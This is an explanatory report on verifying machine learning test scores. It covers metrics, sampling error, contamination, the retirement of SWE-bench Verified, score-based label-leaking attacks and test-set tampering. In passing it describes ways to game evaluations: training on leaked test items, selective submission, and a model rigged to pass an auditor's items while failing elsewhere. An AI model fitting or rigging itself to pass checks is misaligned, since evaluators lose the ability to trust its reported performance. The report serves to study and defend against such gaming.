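# Verifying the Reported Test Scores of Machine Learning Models: Test Data, Settings and Results

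## What a reported test score claims and who has to be trusted

A test score summarises how often a machine learning model gave the right output on cases for which someone had already recorded the right output. Developers publish such scores when they release a model, leaderboards (public tables that rank models) collect them, and buyers compare them. Regulators rely on them too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect standard tests to play a large part in how suppliers of high-risk systems meet the accuracy requirements of the EU's AI Act. Verifying a reported score means giving someone who took no part in the test good reason to believe it.

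Suppose a hospital wants software that flags a disease on chest X-rays. It finds a classifier on a model marketplace, listed with "94% accuracy". The hospital cannot inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, because the developer sells access to the model and keeps the weights private. It has not seen the X-rays used in the test or watched the test being run. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) write in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that buyers of closed models must take developers' evaluations "at face value".

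Four roles recur. The *developer* built the model and gains from a high score. The *tester* supplies the test data. The *platform* is the outside service that hosts, runs or publishes the test. The *verifier* is anyone who checks the score, perhaps a year later. In this case it is the hospital. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, a developer that collects its own test images, runs the model on them and posts the result is also the tester.

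### Three ways a score reaches the reader

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the test and the platform publishes the result. Hugging Face, a company whose Hub hosts models and datasets, works partly this way. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a feature, introduced in February 2026, that reads scores from the model's own folder of files and copies them into leaderboards. Hugging Face's documentation, *Evaluation Results*, requires only the dataset, the task and the value for each score. The exact revision of the dataset and a link to the logs are optional. Outsiders can also propose scores, which the site marks "community" while the proposal is open. Since the files are under version control, a reader can see when someone changed a score, but the change history doesn't show that anybody ran the model.

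Alternatively, the platform runs the test itself. Hugging Face gives a "verified" badge to scores from runs on its own computing service. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a stricter version called PeerBench, modeled on a supervised exam. Developers provide an endpoint, a network address that accepts questions and returns the model's answers. PeerBench gives each test to each model once, then retires the test and makes it public.

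A platform-run test moves much, but not all, of the trust from the developer to the platform. A platform that queries an endpoint cannot tell which model produced the answers. The developer also receives the questions in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*, and could train on them afterwards. A platform that holds the weights avoids both problems, but few developers of commercial models will hand them over. Whoever owns the computers could also, in theory, run a different program and send back false results. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the commercial evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google cryptographically signs its results, so a third party who reads a report has to trust the people behind it to report honestly and completely.

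In the remaining arrangement, the developer provides evidence along with the score. That evidence can be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, or a signed report from protected hardware about which code it loaded. The hospital could check either one without seeing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are still mostly at the research stage. Ansari found that none of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sells them for model outputs, and attributes this to the cost of producing them for large models.

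Outside checks are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark (a shared test set with its metric). In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may come from sampling error, which the comparison ignores, or from different settings rather than dishonesty. Still, they suggest that a single score nobody has reproduced is a weak basis for a purchase. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with public weights. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party, and 22 had copied at least some of the scores of rival models from other reports. Language models classified the reports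 and no human checked the results, so the counts may be slightly off.

Other industries have long combined self-reporting with outside testing. IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) borrows from them the *supplier's declaration of conformity*, an often voluntary document in which the supplier reports its own tests. Certification, by contrast, requires tests by a third party. *FactSheets* opposes letting suppliers choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they may pick flattering ones. It argues that if a standard defined both precisely enough, customers could reproduce the figures, which would remove the burden of third-party testing. The argument works when customers have the test data and can run the model on them. It is much weaker for the hospital, which has no test images, and publishing the images would let the developer train on them.

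### What the 94% is made of

Developers fit a model to a *training set*, a collection of inputs with known answers. A model can memorise those answers, so its score on the training set may be a poor guide to how it performs on other cases. Testing therefore requires a *test set*, which Eriksson and colleagues define as distinct from the training data and as a means to judge performance and generalisation objectively. *Generalisation* is how well a model performs on new cases from the population it will serve, which for the X-ray classifier is the hospital's future patients.

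The test set used for the marketplace listing contains 1,000 X-rays. The disease is present in 100 of them ("positive" images) and absent in 900. The table below, a *confusion matrix*, sorts the classifier's outputs by whether they were right.

| | Output "positive" | Output "negative" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Disease absent | 40 false positives (FP) | 860 true negatives (TN) | 900 |

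*Accuracy* is the share of all outputs that were right: (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 94.0%.

*Precision* is the share of "positive" outputs that were right. Here it is TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 120 = 0.667, so one in three "positive" outputs was wrong.

*Recall* is the share of diseased cases that the classifier detected, TP / (TP + FN). It detected 80 of the 100 diseased cases and missed 20, so its recall is 80 / 100 = 0.80.

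*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Here it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 220 = 0.727.

The same 1,000 outputs thus support both "94%" and "0.73", and a seller will prefer the first. Accuracy looks good here largely because healthy images are so common. A program that ignores the image and always outputs "negative" gets all 900 healthy cases right and all 100 ill cases wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, four points below the classifier's. Its precision is undefined because it never outputs "positive", but the last formula still works and gives an F1 of 0 / 100, or 0.

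### Five parts that can each be false

Reporting a test score amounts to claiming that the named model actually produced the outputs behind the score, on the stated test data and under the stated settings, and that the score was not selected from a larger set of results. Any part of this claim can be false while the rest is true.

A developer can test one model and serve another. South and colleagues imagine a vendor whose safety tuning lowers a model's performance somewhat. The vendor reports the tuned model's safety results but serves the untuned version. Users would have trouble noticing this swap, and just as much trouble noticing a cheaper model served from the same address.

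Other problems with the test data are harder to notice. Test images may also be in the training set, which is called contamination, or someone may have removed the difficult ones from the test set. In *pvCNN*, which considers a marketplace much like the hospital's, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022) worry that a developer who knows the test set in advance will build a model to fit it.

Settings matter even for a simple classifier. The X-ray model probably computes a number between 0 and 1 for each image and outputs "positive" above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. A developer who tries fifty thresholds on the test images and keeps the best has tuned the model on the test set, and the listing would not show it. Readers seldom see such choices. For language models, the settings include the randomness of the output and its maximum length, and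 Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in none.

The computation behind a reported score may never have happened. South and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can invent the model's outputs, or only the total score. Repeating the run to check the score requires the model's weights.

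Every published score may be correct even when less favourable results are withheld. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two models, and published the top scorer. Even if all 27 had been equally good, one would have come out ahead by luck. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for a decentralised leaderboard, calls this *selective submission* and distinguishes it from *cherry-picking*, in which someone filters the comparisons afterwards and shows only the favourable ones.

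| Part of the claim | How it can be false | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model on sale differs from the one in the test | Developer, or whoever hosts the model for users |
| Data | The model trained on test images, or someone swapped images or labels | Developer, tester, or a platform that stores the data |
| Settings | Someone chose the threshold after seeing the test labels | Whoever configures the run |
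| Computation | Nobody ran the model, or someone altered the total | Whoever runs the test or controls the machine |
| Completeness | Weaker runs stayed private | Developer, or a platform that chooses what to list |

When a platform runs the test, it controls the settings and the computation, but the developer still influences which model is submitted and what that model was trained on. A proof gives stronger assurance about the computation than a platform can, because the verifier does not have to trust the party that ran it. On its own, a proof gives little assurance about the data and none that all results were reported, so a developer can prove the best of 27 results without disclosing the other 26.

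### Hashes and commitments

Several of these gaps exist because a person can change a file after making a statement about it. The standard remedy is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is a single word or all the weights of a model. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one pixel of an image gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. If the tester publishes the hash of the 1,000 images and later releases them, anyone can hash the released files and check whether the result matches the published hash.

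However, a hash alone can reveal a short secret. Suppose the tester wants to fix the label of image 17 before the developer submits an output for it, and publishes the hash of "positive". The developer can hash "positive" and "negative", see which one matches, and learn the label. So the tester first draws a long random string *r* and publishes *c* = H(*r*, "positive"), where H is the hash function. Later the tester reveals *r* and the label, and anyone can recompute *c*.

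The value *c* is a *commitment*. It is *hiding* because the developer has no practical way to recover the label from it without *r*. It is also *binding* because the tester could pretend that the label had been "negative" only by finding another random string that gives the same *c*, which means finding two inputs with the same hash.

If the weights are secret, the hospital cannot hash them itself because it will never receive the file. South and colleagues solve this by moving the hashing inside the proof, which then shows that weights with the published hash produced the outputs in question. A commitment does not guarantee that the contents of the file are sound, since a tester can commit to a wrong label and a developer can commit to a model that has memorised the test set. For the same reason, the timing of a commitment matters. If the developer committed to the weights before anyone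 chose the test images, the weights cannot have been fitted to that choice, but a later commitment gives no such assurance.

### Verifiable training, testing and inference

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field into three tasks, which cover a model's training, testing and use. *Verifiable training* certifies that the weights came from a declared training procedure on committed training data. *Verifiable testing* certifies that a metric, such as accuracy or F1, came from evaluating the committed model on the declared test set under a specified protocol. *Verifiable inference* certifies that a particular output came from the specified model on a particular input.

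For the hospital, verifiable testing would cover the 940 correct outputs out of 1,000, and verifiable inference would cover the output for one patient. The hospital may well need both. South and colleagues distinguish a provider who claims a performance that none of its models achieves from a provider who has a good model but serves a different one. A proof of the test result prevents the false claim. To detect the substitution, the hospital also needs a proof for an output it has received, showing the same hash of the weights as in the test. Verifiable training covers how the weights were produced, which neither of the other two proofs shows.

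### Computed as stated, and useful as a prediction

Even a perfect proof that a score was computed as stated does not show that the score predicts performance on new patients, which is what the hospital wants to know. Suppose the developer trained the classifier on the 1,000 test images. The committed weights really do produce 940 correct outputs and the proof is valid, but the classifier may still do far worse on the next 1,000 patients. South and colleagues concede that, in their own system, a model overfitted to the benchmark "would verify and pass all checks". Conversely, a careful developer with fresh test images may honestly report a figure that predicts performance very well, but offer no proof of it.

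Better cryptography alone will not close this gap. *Refereed Learning* (2025) observes that the established methods for checking an untrusted party's computation seem ill-suited to assessing a model's accuracy, even when the model's code is open. Accuracy on future patients depends on their true diagnoses, which no computation on stored files can supply. Someone has to obtain them, which can be expensive. The paper's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Finding the true answer for a single case may require a costly physical experiment. The paper's goal is a verifier that needs only a small, fixed number of such experiments.

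## Judging how far an honest score may be from performance on new data

Suppose the classifier on sale is the one that was tested, and the developer correctly reported that it got 940 of the 1,000 images right. The hospital still has to estimate how well it will do on next year's patients. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) splits the difference between a model's error on an old test set and its error on a new one into three parts. Sampling error arises because the test images are drawn by chance, and another 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. The *adaptivity gap* arises when a developer has fitted the model to the particular items in the old test set, by training on them or by tuning settings on them. The *distribution gap* arises when the new items come from a different population. When a single model scores worse on new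 data, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from adaptation and how much from the change of population.

### Sampling error

Imagine drawing X-rays at random from a very large pool on which the classifier is right with probability p. Count each image as 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Such a count has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of right outputs among n images has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p, is the square root:

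SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) = 0.0075

In about 95% of such draws, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The 95% confidence interval for the classifier is therefore 94% ± 1.5 points, or about 92.5% to 95.5%. Recht and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities rather than an approximation. Here it gives nearly the same range, about 92.3% to 95.4%. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many images. With 10,000 images, the interval never extends more than about one point either side of the measured accuracy.

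F1 is much less certain than accuracy. Its formula leaves out the 860 true negatives, so it depends on only 140 images: 80 true positives, 20 false negatives and 40 false positives. The share of true positives among these is J = 80 / 140 = 0.571, and F1 equals 2J / (1 + J). If we treat the 140 images as a sample, the standard error of J is √(0.571 × 0.429 / 140) = 0.042 and its 95% interval runs from 0.489 to 0.653. Converting both ends gives an F1 between 0.66 and 0.79. This interval is 13 points wide, compared with three for accuracy. Recall is even less certain because it uses only the 100 diseased images. Its interval runs from 72% to 88%, so the classifier might miss between 12% and 28% of diseased patients.

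All of this assumes that the images are independent. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants compete to build the best model for a dataset. In one competition, the roughly 4,000 test items were brain recordings from only seven people. If the 1,000 X-rays came from 300 patients, the effective sample size would be between 300 and 1,000, and the interval would be wider than the formula gives.

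### Contamination

Now suppose the model memorised the answers to a share c of the test items and gets all of those right. On the rest it has its genuine accuracy, a. Then:

reported score = c × 1 + (1 − c) × a = c + (1 − c)a

If a model's genuine accuracy a is 0.80 and it has memorised a share c = 0.20 of the test items, its reported score is 0.20 + 0.64 = 0.84. The leak adds c(1 − a) to the score, so it raises weaker models' scores more. At a = 0.40, the same leak adds 12 points instead of four. A leak that affects some models more than others can also reverse a ranking, since an uncontaminated model with a genuine 0.82 would rank below the one reporting 0.84. The genuine accuracy can be recovered as a = (score − c) / (1 − c). If the X-ray classifier had memorised 40% of the test images, its listed 94% would correspond to a genuine 90%, the same accuracy as a program that always answers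 "negative".

The formula is a simplification, because a model can partly learn an item and the leaked items may be easier or harder than the others. It still shows that even a small c can matter when competing models differ by a point or two.

Leaks can be accidental. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes for language models: web crawls that pick up a benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, and later training on question-and-answer data that resembles it. Some developers also include test items on purpose to improve their leaderboard rank. Leakage also affects other machine learning models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found hundreds of machine learning papers, in many fields, with some form of leakage and overoptimistic results.

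How large c is in practice depends on the benchmark and the model. *MMBench-Live* (2026) quotes the 2023 technical report on the language model Llama 2, which found that over 16% of the items in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, were contaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covered 20 benchmarks and reported that some *base models*, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from test sets. When the study gave leaked items zero credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This adjustment understates what a model can do, since the model would have solved some of the leaked items anyway. In the example above, it would turn 0.84 into 0.64, well below the genuine 0.80. Still, the changed ranking means that anyone who chose a model by its rank may have chosen the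 wrong one.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that became a standard measure of coding ability. Each task comes from a real problem report in an open-source project. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI announced on February 23, 2026, that it had stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

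The audit behind the first reason covered 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description left open. For example, one test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Because the audit picked tasks that models failed, the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set of 500 tasks. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of that set. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

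GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned that parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which release of the software had introduced it. To find out how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task. GPT-5 was given each task and its solution, and could vary its prompts over up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific information the replies contained. All three models reproduced the original human-written fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number.

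OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests were again too strict, which lowers scores, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed, which raises them. A reader can't tell from a single score which effect is larger. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so outsiders can't recompute the scores without the faulty tasks.

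### What contamination tests can and cannot detect

The oldest check searches the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. It requires access to the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely share, and it catches only near-exact copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* notes that it misses paraphrases and translations of a question, even though these also reveal the answer.

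Recall probes like OpenAI's require only access to the model. A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the item, because a model is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of a programmer's comment by chance. The questioner may have given the answer away, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5, its questioner, had not revealed too much. A negative result is weak evidence, because a different prompt might have succeeded and a model can benefit from training on an item without being able to recite it. Neither result gives a value for c in the formula. OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to solve tasks they had trained on, but its announcement gives no estimate of how much this inflated scores.

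Another method compares scores on test items that resemble the training data with scores on items that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the most and least similar items in two popular coding benchmarks. Gaps that large suggest that test items leaked into the training data, but they overstate the leak's effect if common kinds of problem are also easier.

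Some leaks happen during the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history of changes. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed this. An X-ray classifier outputs a number, so it has no text to recite that could reveal a leak. The hospital would have to compare the classifier's results on the listed images with its results on new ones.

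### How repeated scoring leaks the labels

A developer who may submit repeatedly can work out secret labels from the scores. Suppose the platform reports accuracy to a tenth of a point. The developer first submits "negative" for all 1,000 images and gets 90.0%, then changes image 1 to "positive". If the score rises to 90.1%, image 1 shows the disease, and if it falls to 89.9%, it does not. By repeating this for each image, the developer can learn every label in 1,001 submissions without looking at the X-rays.

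Coarser rounding makes this trick harder, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes another that works as long as the rounding error stays below about 1/√n, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 images. The participant submits k lists of coin-flip labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for every image. Each kept list matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list's score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows as √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double the false gain. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score, the final list scored well above chance on those 4,000 and at chance on the other 8,000.

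A developer can do a mild version of this in good faith, by keeping every change that raised the score and dropping the rest. The platform's remedy is to release less information. The *Ladder* mechanism does so as follows, with a step size η (say, one percentage point) that the platform sets in advance:

1. The platform stores the participant's lowest error rate so far. At the start there is none, so the first submission always sets one.
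2. For each new submission, the platform computes the error rate on the test set but doesn't reveal it yet.
3. If the new error rate is lower than the stored one by more than η, the platform rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, stores it and publishes it.
4. Otherwise the platform publishes the stored figure again.

If the stored error rate is 6%, submissions with error rates of 5.6% and 9% both get the reply "6%", while one with 4.7% gets "5%". The participant can no longer see the small fluctuations that both attacks rely on.

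The proof counts possible histories. An error rate between 0 and 1 can drop by η only about 1/η times, and between drops the reply stays the same. However cleverly a participant reacts to the replies, there are limited numbers of reply sequences and hence of classifiers that the participant could end up submitting. An ordinary bound on sampling error then covers all of them at once. With a suitable η, the published figure stays, with high probability, within

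O((log(kn) / n)^(1/3))

of the true error rate of the best classifier submitted so far, where k is the number of submissions. The error grows only with the logarithm of k, whereas under Kaggle's practice of publishing every score almost exactly it can grow as √k. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k) / n), even if participants fix all their classifiers in advance.

This guarantee is weak for a small test set. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, the exact version of the theorem allows an error of about 33 points at 95% confidence. Worst cases are rare, though, and the Ladder did much better in tests. Blum and Hardt also give a version without η, in which a new submission must beat the old one by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between the two. If exactly one of two X-ray classifiers is right on 40 of the 1,000 images, the new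 one needs a net gain of more than six correct answers. This version showed only a small bias under the coin-flip attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, it gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

The Ladder assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if one person uses ten accounts, the platform needs about ten times as many images to keep the same guarantee. The Ladder also has no effect on scores from runs that are never submitted to the platform.

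In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout* for a developer who wants to check many models against one held-out set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, computes a model's accuracy on both the training set and the holdout set, then compares the difference with a threshold that has random noise added. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training accuracy, and the developer learns only that this figure is about right. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise keeps any single holdout item from having much influence on an answer, so a developer cannot fit a model to individual items. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget.

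Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this danger in an experiment. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes, and labelled them at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then selected 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout set. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. However, Thresholdout needs the training set as an input, which the developer of a closed model would not usually give to a platform.

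### Why reuse did less harm than feared

By the late 2010s researchers had reused some test sets for almost a decade, and two studies from 2019 tested whether this had inflated scores. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures long used to compare image classifiers, following the original labelling instructions and drawing pictures from the original sources. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and sampling error explains about one point of that drop.

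The newest models' scores tended to drop least on the new test sets. If repeated tuning on the old test sets had caused the drops, these scores should have dropped most, since the newest models had the most tuning behind them. Each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers could also reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones.

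Roelofs and colleagues avoided that complication by comparing scores on two parts of the same test set. Kaggle usually splits a test set at random, shows scores on the public part during a competition and scores the private part only at the end. In 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, the public and private scores agreed closely. Among the top submissions, the public score was sometimes too high, typically by less than a point. The clear exceptions had non-random splits or very small test sets, one of which had 90 public items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items, ten times the number used for the X-ray listing.

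Blum and Hardt had partly explained this by noting that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. Incentives probably helped too. Kaggle awards its prizes on the private scores, so participants gain nothing by overfitting to the public ones. On a marketplace, models sell on their public scores, so the Kaggle result is less reassuring there.

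Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study, has since become more worried. His 2025 essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that in the ImageNet years rankings carried over from one dataset to another while absolute scores did not. Language models put even the rankings in doubt, because developers train them on web crawls and nobody can control how much material resembling the test each model has seen. A worse model may therefore score higher because it saw more of that material. Hardt's remedy is to train every model further on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that differences in earlier exposure matter less, but this requires the developers' cooperation when the weights are private. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To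 Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summed up Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to rank models, and as a certificate, to confirm the level of a score. A hospital needs the compass to choose between two classifiers, but it needs the certificate to decide whether missing one diseased patient in five is acceptable. The ImageNet replication gives little reason to trust a benchmark as a certificate.

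### Moving to another hospital

The X-ray classifier's test set had 10% diseased images. In the first three rows below, only the mix of patients varies. The classifier's recall stays at 80% and it still raises false alarms on 40 of every 900 healthy patients (4.4%), so the results follow by arithmetic. The last row is a hypothetical example in which a hospital's X-ray machines produce different-looking images, making the classifier's error rates worse.

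| Patients | Recall | False alarms among healthy | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set, 10% diseased | 80% | 4.4% | 94.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Screening clinic, 2% diseased | 80% | 4.4% | 95.2% | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Specialist ward, 30% diseased | 80% | 4.4% | 90.9% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Different machines, 10% diseased | 65% | 10% | 87.5% | 0.42 | 0.51 |

At the screening clinic, accuracy goes up, but almost three in four alarms are false. A hospital that knows its own share of diseased patients can make this correction if the listing gives the whole confusion matrix and not just "94%". To correct for the different machines, it needs to test the classifier on its own labelled images. If 2% of patients are diseased, it would need about 5,000 X-rays to get a sample with 100 diseased patients, and recall would still be uncertain by eight percentage points either way.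 Roelofs and colleagues suspected that such shifts were a more pressing problem than reuse of test sets.

A score can also mislead because users judge the outputs differently from the test. The research organisation METR asked maintainers of software projects to review code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so the finding helps interpret the score but does not establish a limit on what agents can do.

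A zero-knowledge proof that the classifier got 940 of the 1,000 images right would not remove any of these errors, because it would only prove the score on the test file as it stands.

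## Choosing the test data and showing that they were not changed

Whoever keeps a test file can edit it. The X-ray classifier got 60 of its 1,000 images wrong. If someone quietly deletes 30 of those before publishing the score, accuracy rises from 94.0% to 96.9% (940 of 970) and F1 from 0.73 to 0.84. Recall is even easier to raise, because deleting the 20 diseased images that the classifier missed, 2% of the file, increases it from 80% to 100%.

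A reader who knows that the test set should contain 1,000 images would notice that 30 are missing, but relabelling images keeps the total at 1,000. If the tester changes the recorded answers of 30 wrongly classified images to match the classifier's outputs, accuracy becomes 97.0% on the full set. Replacing the 30 images with ones that the classifier gets right has the same effect. If each new image has the same diagnosis as the one it replaces, the share of diseased images also stays at 10%. The tester needs the classifier's outputs to choose which images to change, so these edits happen after a first run.

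Giving the developer the test items in advance can do far more damage, even though the file stays the same. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a developer who has seen the auditor's test items. The developer trains the model on every test item with its correct label, surrounded by slightly altered copies with wrong labels. The resulting model is right on the test items and wrong almost everywhere else. In one attack, it scored over 99% on the auditor's items and under 30% on fresh ones from the same population. A zero-knowledge proof of the 99% score would be valid, and so would a proof that the developer had run the training procedure correctly, because only the training data are rigged. Two standard statistical tests for differences between the training and test data regularly found none. The main experiments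 used decision trees, a simple kind of model, on tables such as census and credit records. Preliminary runs suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too.

### Public, secret and newly collected test sets

Checking test items requires access to them, and anyone with access can also cheat by training a model on them.

| Test set | Who can check the items | Who can train on them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone |
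| Secret | The tester, and any auditor the tester admits | Anyone who receives the items during a run or through a leak |
| Newly collected | The tester at first, and everyone else if the tester publishes them after the test | Only developers of later models, if the developer fixed the tested model before the collection began |

If the test set is public, the hospital can look at the images and ask its own radiologists about doubtful labels. But Weng and colleagues rule out public test data for a marketplace because models could be fitted to it. They also expect that a sufficiently varied test set will need several sources, so the hospital would have to trust more testers. Newly collected images avoid most of these problems, but experts have to label a new batch for each test.

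In some fields, new test items are easy to produce. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests language models on the calculations that medical physicists do, such as working out a radiation dose. A program generates each item from a number called a seed and computes the correct answer. Ten public seeds for each type and level of question give 600 practice items, while a secret 32-byte key determines the seeds of the 1,200 test items. If the test items leak, a new key produces a new set. Outsiders can inspect the program and the practice items, so they can judge what kinds of questions are in the test without seeing the test items. No program can do this for X-rays, because the correct answers are the diagnoses of real patients.

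### Marker strings

The makers of a test set can help keep it out of training data by putting a *canary string*, a unique random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. The string also helps detect leaks, since a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on something that contained it. The practice of adding these strings began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models.

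A canary string protects only against accidental training on test items, and only if developers know of it. As *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, it doesn't stop developers who want the test items in their training data. Its record is poor even among well-known developers. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce BIG-bench's string. Google searches for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on the string. The post considers this weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it also catches questions that people have copied without the string.

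A model that recites BIG-bench's string may not have seen the questions, because other benchmarks have adopted the string as part of their own and it appears in blog posts about evaluation. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents treat people differently according to their names, puts its own string only on the private items. The public items serve as a control for measuring false alarms. But the project's public code repository also contains the string, so a model could have learned it there. For X-rays, the string could go in the text fields of the image files. A careful developer could search for it, but it couldn't reveal that a classifier had trained on them, because the classifier outputs no text.

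### Fixing the test set with one published hash

The tester can make later edits detectable by committing to the whole test set before anyone runs the model:

1. *Choose a canonical format.* Two programs may save the same X-ray as different bytes, which would give different hashes. The tester therefore specifies the image format, the spelling of the labels and the order of the items, so that anyone who hashes an unchanged item gets the same result.
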